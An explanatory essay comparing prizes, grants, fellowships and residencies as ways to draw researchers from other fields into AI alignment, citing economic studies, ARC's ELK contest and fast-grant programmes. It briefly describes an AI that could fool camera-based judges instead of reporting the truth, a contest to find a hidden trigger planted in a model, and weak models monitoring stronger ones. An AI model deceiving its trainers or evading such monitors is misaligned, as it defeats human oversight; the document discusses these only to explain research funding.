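# Prizes, grants and fellowships as ways to bring researchers from other fields into AI alignment

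## Three ways of paying newcomers to alignment research

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, reliably do what their designers and users intend. Between 2017 and 2026, funders who wanted mathematicians, philosophers, physicists and others to take up this work paid them in three main ways: open prizes for ideas, grants for proposed work, and fellowships or residencies under a mentor.

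Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by training it towards the answers people prefer, which works only as long as people can judge those answers. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals, gives the example of a model far beyond human ability that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. Alignment researchers look for methods that would still work in that situation. Some try to use AI systems to help people check the work of other AI systems, and some study a model's internal workings in the hope of building a lie detector.

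Here, a researcher from another field is someone whose training or earlier work was outside both alignment and machine learning. Funders want such people mainly because other subjects may already have the tools alignment needs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes two grants to such researchers. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design, the study of rules and incentives. They will apply it to AI systems and study what changes when a designer can make an agent forget. Nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a training run will produce. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli have an alternative training method that follows a known probability distribution,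 which might make the outcome easier to steer.

A similar argument applies to biologists. Principles of Intelligence, an organisation formerly called PIBBSS, pairs neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists with alignment mentors because they all already study complex and intelligent behaviour. Philosophers bring a long literature on intention, belief and deception, concepts that alignment researchers want to define precisely enough to test for. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sorts the institute's open questions by discipline and advises readers to skip to their own.

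Others think deep machine-learning skill matters more. OpenAI's fuller notice for the same grants called the task "a solvable machine learning problem". MATS, a nonprofit that runs a large alignment fellowship, interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that technical organisations strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, although most expected people who invent new agendas to become more valuable within two years.

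### The instruments

In an open prize, a funder promises money to whoever submits the best answers to a stated question, and pays after judging the work. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute prizes, which pay for meeting a set target, from relative prizes, which pay for the best entry. The Ansari XPRIZE was an absolute prize of $10 million for the first private reusable spacecraft to reach 100 kilometres twice in two weeks. The US defence research agency DARPA offered a relative prize of $2 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course. An absolute prize requires a funder who can specify success in advance. The paper uses AI safety as its example of a problem where funders can't do this, because they can name the danger without knowing what a verifiably safe system would look like. They can still rank entries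 against each other, so an open prize for alignment ideas is usually relative in practice.

A grant is money that a funder pays in advance for a proposed project or a period of work. Some grants fund a specific research question and method, while others fund a researcher and leave the agenda open. The Alignment Project offers up to £1 million per project, and sometimes more. According to UK AISI, one round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, then helped 101 shortlisted applicants refine their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60.

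A fast grant has a short application and a decision within weeks. OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, promised an answer within four weeks of the closing date, and did not require experience in alignment.

A mentored fellowship pays someone to do research for a fixed period under an experienced researcher, usually as part of a cohort. MATS offered its autumn 2026 cohort ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Fellows at the AI company Anthropic work for four months on projects that mentors pitch to them, and they need no doctorate, publications or previous machine-learning experience. Iliad (2026), which recruits for applied mathematics, announced fellowships of 11 and 14 weeks and said it was adding cohorts because "timelines are short."

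A residency is a fixed-term paid post inside a laboratory for people new to its field. OpenAI started a six-month residency in 2022, with a research track for people accomplished in a subject such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the company was taking about 30 residents a year, paying them an annualised salary of $210,000, and making permanent offers to nearly all who performed well. OpenAI recruits residents for AI research in general, so a successful resident does not necessarily become an alignment researcher.

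Programme names are unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 call included a "fellowship" that gave graduate students a $75,000 stipend and $75,000 for computing and research over one year. The announcement mentioned no mentor, so this fellowship is a grant under the definitions above. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertises six weeks with established mentors for mathematicians and physicists, in London or remotely. This residency is a mentored fellowship, because no laboratory employs the participants. A programme's terms matter more than its name, and the table lists the usual terms. Fast grants share the grant column because they differ from other grants mainly in the application.

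| | Open prize | Grant | Mentored fellowship | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the money arrives | After judging | Before or during the work | Weekly or monthly, during the work | As a salary |
| Who carries the risk of failure | The entrant | The funder | Mostly the funder | Mostly the laboratory |
| What the funder judges | A result | A plan, and the people behind it | A person | A person |
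| Help that comes with the money | Usually none | Sometimes computing and advice | A mentor, computing, a cohort, often housing | Colleagues, the laboratory's own tools, staff benefits |
| How long it lasts | One payment | The length of the project, often a year or more | About six weeks to four months | About six months |

Some of these categories overlap. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that helps pay for the Alignment Project, advertised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits across the fund, plus support from UK AISI's researchers. A grantee who uses that support has something close to a mentor.

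### Push and pull

Economists distinguish push funding, which subsidises research input, from pull funding, which rewards research output (Rietzke 2015, *Push or Pull?*). An open prize is pull funding. Grants, fellowships and residencies are push funding, although a possible job offer at the end adds some pull to a fellowship or residency.

Pull funding is attractive because researchers who earn nothing if they fail have a strong reason to work hard on the right thing. One drawback Clancy and colleagues identify is that entrants must support themselves until the funder pays. The longer the wait, the more the pool of entrants narrows to people with money. A prize can then lower the overall chance of success, because those who cannot afford to wait may include the people most likely to succeed.

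The other drawback of prizes is that when the criteria are vague, the funder can always decide that the work fell short, and researchers who foresee this put in less effort. In an example from Clancy and colleagues, a grant can be for "work to improve pandemic preparedness", whereas a prize might need to specify a universal vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. The wording of most alignment questions is currently much closer to the grant's. A funder can reduce the problem by guaranteeing to pay the best entries whatever their absolute quality, but may then end up paying for weak ones.

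### The newcomer's calculation

For someone deciding whether to enter a contest, the financial side comes down to one line:

expected gain = (chance of winning × sum) − (hours spent × value of an hour)

Suppose a contest offers $50,000, a given entrant has a 2% chance of winning it, and a serious entry takes 100 hours. The first term is $1,000, or $10 for each hour of work. A student with no better-paid use for the time roughly breaks even. An engineer whose hour is worth $75 loses $6,500 on average. The same prize therefore appeals most to people whose time is cheap, unless the entrant also values the reputation or enjoys the problem. (The sums and odds in the real alignment contests varied widely.)

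*Personal review of participation in the Open Philanthropy* calculates what one entry earned per hour in a contest outside AI, on causes that philanthropists might fund. The entrant estimates that two colleagues spent about 220 hours on a report about indoor air quality, which won an honourable mention worth $500, a little over $2 an hour. Writing up their existing notes in 20 hours would have earned the $200 that every good-faith entry received, or $10 an hour. The entrant was glad of the recognition and found the deadline useful, but would not have entered if the report hadn't already been part of the job, and suspected that prizes put off people whose time is valuable. This is one person's experience of one contest with a steep prize structure, but the same calculation applies to any contest where most of the money goes to a few winners.

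Applicants for grants face a similar sum. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, write an applicant's payoff as

(*v*₀ + *v*) × *η* − (1 − *k*) × *c*

Here *v* is the scientific value of the project, *v*₀ is any private benefit of holding a grant, such as promotion, and *η* is the chance of funding. The science the applicant could have done instead of preparing the proposal is *c*, and *k* is the share of *c* that the applicant recovers because writing a proposal sharpens ideas. In the model, a researcher whose best possible payoff is negative does not apply. Unlike a losing entry in a prize contest, which is finished work that someone may use, a losing proposal is mostly lost time. Gross and Bergstrom find that when few applicants can win, the time lost across all of them may rival the value of the science that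 the grants support. Their numerical examples are illustrative and not fitted to data.

Applying for a fellowship takes little time. MATS estimates one to two hours, and Iliad about ten minutes. Accepting one can mean losing income, and how much depends heavily on who is paying. Principles of Intelligence offered $4,000 a month for summer 2026. Anthropic offered its May and July 2026 cohorts $3,850 a week, or roughly $16,700 a month, close to what an OpenAI resident earned a year earlier. An engineer on $150,000 a year who takes ten weeks of unpaid leave gives up about $29,000 in salary. A stipend of $5,000 a month would replace about $11,500 of that, before counting free housing and meals. An engineer whose employer won't hold the post open would also lose the job.

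A newcomer with a job and no contacts in alignment first has to learn which problems are open, which ideas others have already tried, and what the people judging the work would count as progress. Nobody pays for those months of reading, whether the newcomer then seeks a prize, a grant or a fellowship. A prize requires a finished answer, which the newcomer has to write in the evenings, often without a knowledgeable reader. A grant committee wants a credible plan, and at the Alignment Project the institute helped only shortlisted applicants with theirs. Fellowships provide guidance but generally require full-time work. For its fellowship, Anthropic also checks references, tests applicants' technical skills and expects fluent Python. It doesn't sponsor visas or guarantee a job afterwards.

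References are a particular difficulty for people from other fields. In interviews that MATS held about hiring, the strongest signal was having worked directly with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Ordinary academic letters counted for little because, in the write-up's words, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A mid-career physicist may have excellent letters from physicists whom nobody in alignment knows. Fellowship admissions may work differently from hiring, but most people who gave up their present job would be doing so to get a job in alignment. A contest that hides entrants' names removes this obstacle at the judging stage, but entrants still have to do the reading unpaid.

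### A common yardstick

The number of people a programme pays is weak evidence that it brought anyone into the field. Three terms allow a fairer comparison of prizes, grants and fellowships.

A *lasting researcher* is a recipient whose main work is still alignment at least two years after they were first paid. This rule is strict for a field that has grown so recently. As of December 2026, it excludes everyone first paid after December 2024, including all of the Alignment Project's grantees and all of Anthropic's fellows, the first of whom started in early 2025. These programmes may still produce lasting researchers, but it is too early to count them.

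A *lasting idea* is one that people other than its author still test, extend or use in work from 2025 or 2026. People and ideas need to be counted separately, because a contest winner can return to philosophy while others build on the winning entry, and a fellow can stay for a decade without producing anything that others pick up.

*Additionality* is the share of an outcome that would not have happened without the money. Clancy and colleagues advise funders to ask whether existing programmes already lead people to do what a new one would pay for. Additionality is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the money.

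A hypothetical physicist wins $20,000 in an alignment contest in 2022, and in 2026 she works full time on alignment at a nonprofit. She is a lasting researcher, and the contest's organisers could reasonably list her among their winners who stayed. But she had accepted the nonprofit's offer a month before she heard of the contest. She would have come and stayed without the prize, so its additionality for her career is zero.

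## The case for open prizes

Supporters of open prizes argue that nobody can tell in advance who will have a useful idea about alignment. A grant committee has to choose people or plans before the work exists, and applicants know things about their own abilities that they can't easily prove to a stranger, particularly when their record is in another subject. With a prize, they decide for themselves whether they have something to offer. If the best candidate were obvious, the funder could pay that person directly, and a contest would waste the other entrants' time.

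The usual historical example is the prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a reliable way to find a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the judges, insisted that only an astronomical method could work (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009, *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*). John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, instead built a clock that provided a practical solution. A grant committee of astronomers would probably have turned him down. But although he solved the problem in the 1750s, he waited until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter dispute over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*).

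A prize also requires no credentials, and a contest that hides names spares newcomers the search for references that people in alignment would trust.

The funder of an open prize pays only for results, and sometimes pays much less than the results cost to produce. Brunt and colleagues note that the 26 teams competing for the Ansari XPRIZE spent more than $100 million in total, over ten times the prize. Advocates of AI safety prizes add that many potential donors hold investments in AI companies that may grow quickly, so paying later could cost them much less than paying now. By then, AI systems might also do some of the judging. If independent judges apply published criteria, employees of AI companies can fund safety research with less suspicion that they are choosing friendly recipients.

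Finally, a contest can be a hiring test. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote that the contest "exists mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC".

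ARC's puzzle concerned an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and traps. Its trainers reward it for answers that human judges believe. An AI that tells the truth about the diamond gives the same answers as one that predicts what a person watching the cameras would conclude, until someone tampers with a camera in a way that people can't detect. Entrants had to propose a training method that would favour the truthful AI. ARC would then look for a situation in which the method could reward deception. Its write-up included several proposals and the counterexamples that defeated them, so newcomers could see what an attempt looked like.

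ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Karnofsky thought that a general technical background was probably very important and a background in alignment was not. In his view, much of what the job required was a willingness to keep asking naive questions until the answers made sense. A few pages of attempted solutions can show this much better than a CV. A failed proposal may still reveal a promising researcher, so a hiring contest can succeed even if no one solves the problem. Karnofsky also warned that most entrants would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules.

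### Evidence from outside AI

InnoCentive is a website where companies post research problems and offer cash for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 firms, most of which had already tried to solve them in their own laboratories. Anyone could register, and the firms judged entries without knowing who had sent them. The average prize was about $30,000. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted an answer and 59 won. The firms declared 49 problems (about 30%) solved.

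The researchers then surveyed the people who had submitted entries and received 320 complete replies. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after adjustment for hours of work and for who chose to enter. One problem, about a delivery system for a food-grade polymer, had four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin, and an industrial scientist. Each used an approach that was familiar in their own field but new to the firm.

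So outsiders can win, but the measured advantage is small and statistically weak. The 3.3% figure is significant only at the 10% level, and the relationship weakened further when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. Entrants rated their own distance from the problem at 2.9 on average, where 4 meant the edge of their field, so the typical entrant was working on something fairly familiar. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the advantage would reverse at greater distances, because people who thought themselves too far from a problem may never have entered.

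Another of Jeppesen and Lakhani's results matters more to a funder who wants newcomers to stay. Nearly three-quarters of the winners said they had built partly or fully on a solution that they or others had already developed. In one case, a protein crystallographer solved a toxicology problem with methods common in her own field. This is close to what alignment funders hope for when they approach economists or physicists. But winning gave her no particular reason to become a toxicologist, and Jeppesen and Lakhani did not follow what winners did next. Their study is reasonable evidence that a contest can find an existing idea in another field, but it does not show that a contest can recruit the person who had it.

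Brunt and colleagues studied competitions for farm machinery held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, which drew 15,032 entries and gave 1,986 awards. The society generally announced the categories and prizes a year ahead, so the economists could test whether a larger prize or a medal attracted more entrants to a category.

Categories with twice the prize money had about 7% more entrants, and each extra medal was associated with about 12% more. The society's gold medal was associated with 53% more, but that figure shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for the prize money in the same category. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. The average award covered only about a third of the price of a machine, so inventors were probably competing for the society's approval, which they could advertise to buyers.

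The economists also counted patents, since more entrants need not mean more invention. Over the full century, they found no detectable effect of prizes on patenting. Their clearest results come from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated categories on a fixed three-year cycle and so could not steer prizes towards already booming fields. In those years, a gold medal was associated with 12% to 16% more patents in its category, while doubling the cash was associated with less than 1% more. A funder who wants to attract academics to alignment might reasonably give the judges' standing as much attention as the prize money.

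Brunt and colleagues found that announcing a prize did not measurably change the odds that an inventor would switch from one category of machine to another. They took this as an encouraging sign that prizes created new work instead of diverting inventors from something else. Alignment funders want to divert researchers from other fields, so for them this is the least encouraging result. The comparison is loose, because every category was agricultural and the switching test covered only inventors who appeared in the records repeatedly. It could not detect a clockmaker who built farm machinery for the first time. In the journal version of the paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) also soften their claim and attribute part of the increase to redirected effort.

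### Whether judges can check the answers

Judges in both studies could tell a working answer from a failed one. The agricultural society's engineer built an instrument to measure how much pull each plough needed. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that bound sheaves of corn. It tested the entries in a field and gave the medal to nobody, but an improved machine won it a year later. InnoCentive's staff worked with each firm's scientists to write a two- or three-page statement explaining how the firm would judge success.

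Checking entries was expensive even in the society's competitions. The society awarded roughly £13,300 in prize money (in 1871 prices) over 91 shows, while by one estimate its trials cost £2,000 a year in the 1870s. Brunt and colleagues cite cost as a major reason it later held fewer competitions.

Even for a mathematical proof, which should be the ideal case for a prize because software can check every step, a funder may also want something that takes people years to judge. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. According to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had produced with the company's model Claude. A computer program has verified the proof, but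 the institute has not paid. Its rules also require that mathematicians understand and broadly accept a proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026).

Solutions to some AI safety problems are nearly as easy to check as a proof. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the hidden trigger in a model, a secret input that makes it behave differently. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they could recognise the right answer immediately. A contest about controlling untrusted AI would be a little harder to design. Entrants might use a weak model to catch harmful actions by a stronger one, and win by reaching a set detection rate within a fixed computing budget. The score would be clear, but an entry that did well on the organisers' test might do badly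 against a model that behaved differently.

A conceptual proposal like an ELK entry is even harder to judge. ARC could reject an entry as soon as someone thought of a situation in which it failed. This gave quick feedback and made daily progress possible. Karnofsky saw that as an advantage because alignment theory has no natural way to show whether an insight matters, and people can spend years on "fake progress". But failing to find a counterexample doesn't establish that a proposal works. The judges may not have thought hard enough, or the proposal may be too vague to refute.

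A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after spending about 16 hours considering a very large alignment prize. The main obstacle was finding a question whose solver could clearly demonstrate success. Successful past prizes had often set engineering problems with an obvious "victory state". Serious people might also not take part if the standard were only "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work". The researcher called the study very preliminary, and its cost estimates are little more than guesses. In the middle scenario, a $1 billion prize would attract about 175,000 hours of research, which works out to around $5,700 an hour if someone won. The researcher doubted that a $100 million prize would attract many fewer entries.

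One advocate of more AI safety prizes thinks the best targets are probably technical ways to verify how data centres use their chips, because a funder can specify these in detail. The same advocate is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, or to some narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. A funder could instead promise billions for "solving alignment" and pay only if a diverse panel of researchers agreed with high certainty that it had been solved, but this would leave the many smaller advances along the way unrewarded. Annual prizes for the best papers would reward those advances, but the judging would be subjective and would take up the time of experts whose research the field needs.

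These difficulties mainly weaken the case for using prizes to buy solutions. A contest meant to find people needs judges who can recognise promising reasoning, which is much easier than deciding whether an alignment method would work on a system more capable than they are.

### When AI writes the entries

By 2026 AI had made it much easier to produce a plausible entry. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, argues that mathematical journals and conferences should require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. The essay is part of a series that starts from the complaint that AI makes papers easy to write while they remain hard to referee.

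Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, show how AI can add to expert judges' workload. Like an open prize, STOC lets anyone submit and relies on a limited number of specialists to rank the entries. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for the 2027 conference. STOC then listed 1,665, despite a new limit of five submissions per author. Even if only one of the programme committee's 99 members read each paper, that would be about 17 papers per member. People who don't understand their own papers can't account for the whole increase, since AI also makes capable theorists faster, but the committee has to read the papers either way.

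The organisers were also worried about what a good paper now says about its author. AI tools, STOC explains, let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such an author might be unable to answer basic questions after a talk. The 2027 rules therefore ask for more than a paper:

- All authors must be human, and reviewers see their names.
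- The submitted papers are public.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes that explains the work.
- Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch the video, but they allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

An alignment contest could copy most of these rules, but some of them would weaken the original case for prizes. Once judges know entrants' names, they may favour people they have heard of, and outsiders lose one of the main advantages of a contest. A video tests understanding, but it also favours confident speakers and makes entering more work. The agricultural society used a milder remedy for frivolous entries, charging non-members a fee of five shillings and refunding it if the entry proved new.

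AI can also solve some well-posed problems outright, which makes it harder to judge an entrant's ability from a win. The Riemann prize is an extreme case. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided who deserved the credit, according to a report in the Chinese outlet IT之家, *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Alpöge has written that he steered Claude towards the right framework and that the model then finished the argument brilliantly. OpenAI, which announced a solution to another of the seven problems in September, has said it will not claim the money.

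A funder who only wants the answer need not care who found it, but if a model can solve the problem on request, the funder can run the model and skip the contest. A funder who is hiring has more reason to worry, because a winning entry no longer shows how much of the thinking was the entrant's own. The entry is still some evidence of ability, since skill in directing AI is useful in alignment research. But it is much weaker evidence than it was in 2022, and an employer would need to follow it with an interview or a paid trial.

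The problems whose answers are easiest to check are often the ones AI can work on directly. Newcomers from philosophy or physics may have more to add where the question itself is unclear, but prize judges have the least basis for assessing entries on those problems.

Supporters reply that AI can help with the judging too. STOC lets reviewers use language models if the authors consent, and it made submissions public partly so that this wouldn't breach confidentiality. The 2026 conference had already offered authors an optional automated review. For proofs and code, AI could save much of the time it takes to judge the extra entries, and a funder who pays several years from now could use better models than today's.

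The reply is less convincing for conceptual alignment work. STOC expects reviewers to evaluate papers themselves and to use AI only in support. If a funder instead trained a model on expert ratings to rank alignment proposals, the model might learn which proposals persuade experts rather than which ones work, the same problem as in ARC's vault example. The model could still remove duplicates and point out known counterexamples, so that experts could spend their time on the remaining entries.

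## The case for grants

The case for grants starts with established researchers who have a track record and might well work on alignment, but only if someone funds the work while they do it. A physics professor with four doctoral students, for example, cannot easily spend a summer on a contest that may pay nothing. The students need their stipends whatever the judges decide, and experiments on AI models may need more computing power than the department owns.

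A grant to a professor can also bring in a whole group. If it supports two students and a postdoctoral researcher, four people take up the problem, and the students may write their theses on it without leaving their own discipline. They then don't have to apply to a doctoral program in a new field, where the change of subject can lower their chance of admission. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines doctoral applicants at one US institution, which admitted 15% of all applicants. On average, those who changed subject were about 5% less likely to get in (0.8 percentage points), even after controlling for academic achievement.

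OpenAI justified its 2023 call for proposals partly by urgency, because it believed that AI far more capable than people could arrive within ten years. It also thought the field was young enough to have "lots of low-hanging fruit". If so, paying skilled researchers to start at once makes more sense than waiting for new specialists to graduate. OpenAI expected newcomers to make "enormous contributions" because it saw alignment as a solvable machine-learning problem. That is a good reason to fund machine-learning researchers who are new to alignment, but a weaker reason to fund philosophers or physicists, who would have to learn machine learning first.

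The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project sorts its questions by discipline because the institute thinks alignment needs tools from many fields. The institute deliberately chose areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. Some sections are more detailed, mostly because its staff and collaborators had worked on those areas. Applicants may also propose something that isn't listed. An economist can read the economics questions and see fairly quickly whether a familiar method applies, with less unpaid reading beforehand.

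### What it costs to move a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also issues calls for proposals on narrow subjects, such as therapies for opioid abuse, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. Myers looked at which scientists applied to these calls and how far each call's subject was from their earlier work.

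To measure that distance, he used a score that compares the topics in two documents, *a* and *b*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), summed over all topics *j*

*w*(*j*, *x*) = *λ*(*j*, *x*) × √(1 / *f*(*j*))

Here *f*(*j*) is how common topic *j* is across all documents, and *λ*(*j*, *x*) rises with how often the topic appears in document *x*. Two documents score highly if the same rare topics appear often in both. Myers then modelled a scientist's expected payoff from applying as *V* = *W* − *C*. The expected reward, *W*, depends on the money on offer, the number of rivals and the similarity score. The cost of entering, *C*, also depends on similarity. The pattern of who applied to what then indicates how much extra money makes up for a given loss of similarity.

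Getting researchers to change direction even slightly takes a lot of money. A move of one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year according to the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In the paper's online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an easy next project. A DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, still in rhesus monkeys, is one standard deviation further away, and the virologist would want four times the expected funding to be equally willing to do it.

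In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that a 30% change in research direction costs about $4 million, far more than the usual NIH grant. Larger sums attracted more applicants, but similarity to the call mattered much more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

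Part of this cost is specific to laboratory biology, where a single instrument often costs more than $100,000. A mathematician who takes up alignment has no instruments to replace. The other obstacles that Myers lists, including specialised knowledge, personal taste and social influences, apply to mathematicians as much as to virologists. Moving from string theory to alignment is also a much bigger change than moving from one monkey vaccine to another. The NIH data cover only moves within biomedical research, so they don't show how much funding that change would require. They do suggest that a funder may attract more researchers from another discipline by rewriting its questions in that discipline's language than by doubling its grants, which supports the UK institute's approach.

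Myers also tested whether winners did what the NIH wanted. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of budget limits unrelated to their proposals. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Some of those scientists would have passed the two-year test for a lasting researcher before returning to their earlier topics.

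Redirecting scientists is expensive, but it may still be worthwhile. In the 2018 draft, Myers judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. The published version is more favourable because the scientists who pursued targeted grants appeared to be more productive, which may more than cover the additional cost. Myers also knew of no grant whose purpose was simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Funders nearly always expect papers. An alignment funder that paid a physicist to read for six months before asking for any results would be offering something the grants in this study did not.

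Researchers disagree about how changing fields affects the quality of a scientist's work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) discusses a large study in which the impact of research fell as scientists moved further from their previous focus. The evaluator praised the data but thought that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the fall. By contrast, *Become a better you* (2021) found that, across careers, the more an author's later papers differed in subject from the early ones, the more their impact had improved. This is a correlation, and scientists whose early work attracted little notice had more reason to change subject and more room to improve.

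### Long grants that tolerate failure

If the effect of an ordinary grant fades within five years, a funder might try longer, more flexible support. The best-known evidence for this is *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso. They studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that supports people for years at a time, lets them change plans, and is lenient at the first review. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and pay for more specific projects.

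The economists compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, and weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled the first group's. The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that earned fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work, and the subjects of their papers changed more. This is what one would expect if long-term funding encourages people to try things that might not work.

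José Luis Ricón, who writes about science funding on the site Nintil, thinks the effect is so large that it may not be real. He also doubts that the model would scale, because HHMI supports a narrow elite, and notes that Azoulay has expressed the same doubt. An HHMI appointment brings more money and prestige as well as more time, so it is hard to attribute the effect to the institute's patience alone. The institute may also have chosen researchers whose promise was not visible in their past publications.

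Unlike HHMI, an alignment funder also needs its researchers to study a particular subject. A physicist with five years of unrestricted money can return to studying black holes in the second year. The funder can require the money to be spent on alignment and leave the method open, but then it needs a way to tell whether the physicist is still working on alignment.

### Where the fast grant came from

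The fast grant in its current form dates from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Fortune (2023), Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen settled on the idea in a five-minute call in March 2020, while leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new virus. About ten days later they opened Fast Grants, with an application form that took less than half an hour, and promised a decision within 48 hours. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* cites as a model a wartime US research committee that could review a project within a week and have it authorised the next day.

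Collison, Cowen and the biologist Patrick Hsu described the results in the online magazine Future in 2021. They had expected a few hundred applications but received 4,000 serious ones in the first week. During 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants. Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed the applications. At least three read each application that won money, but they did not have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two people strongly supported. Later rounds took up to two weeks, while the NIH says it typically takes 200 to 600 days.

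Speed matters to alignment funders because the systems under study keep changing. By the end of a 600-day review, the newest models that a researcher proposed to test for deception may be obsolete. A professor who had become curious about alignment may also have committed the next two years to something else by then.

The founders surveyed their recipients:

- 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months.
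- 57% spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.
- 78% would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely.
- 62% would pursue work outside their usual field.

The last figure is the most encouraging for attracting physicists or economists, since it suggests that many scientists stay in their field partly because their funders expect it. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents had just received money from the programme that surveyed them. Myers observed how scientists responded to actual funding for a different topic, and they mostly stayed close to their existing work. The founders are also cautious about the 64%. They think it quite possible that most recipients would eventually have found the money elsewhere, and guess that the grants sped up some important work by about six months.

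Fast Grants also accepted only people who ran their own research groups and were already working on COVID-19, so it did not recruit anyone to a new subject. OpenAI's alignment grants had the same name but required no experience in alignment. The pandemic programme is therefore good evidence that a small team can choose reasonable projects quickly, but very little evidence that fast funding changes what people study.

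Many scientists did change subject in 2020. About a third of the respondents to a survey in *Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* reported working on COVID-19 that year. Most can't have needed $4 million to switch. The obvious emergency, closed laboratories and journals' interest in the subject probably had more influence than any grant. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* warns that many of the new authors may have lacked the right background and that work done so quickly may be unreliable. A funder that tries to enlarge alignment research quickly runs the same risks.

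### Relabelled work and cautious reviewers

Applicants can use the funder's terms to describe work they already do. OpenAI's list of eligible subjects included adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, which was already an established topic in machine learning. Someone with a half-finished project on fooling image classifiers could add a paragraph about superhuman AI and apply. Good Science Project's *Three thoughts on "high-risk" research* describes a similar problem at US agencies, where a request for "transformative" research can bring in many proposals with inflated claims. The pattern among Myers's applicants is also consistent with this, since those most likely to answer a call were people whose work already matched it.

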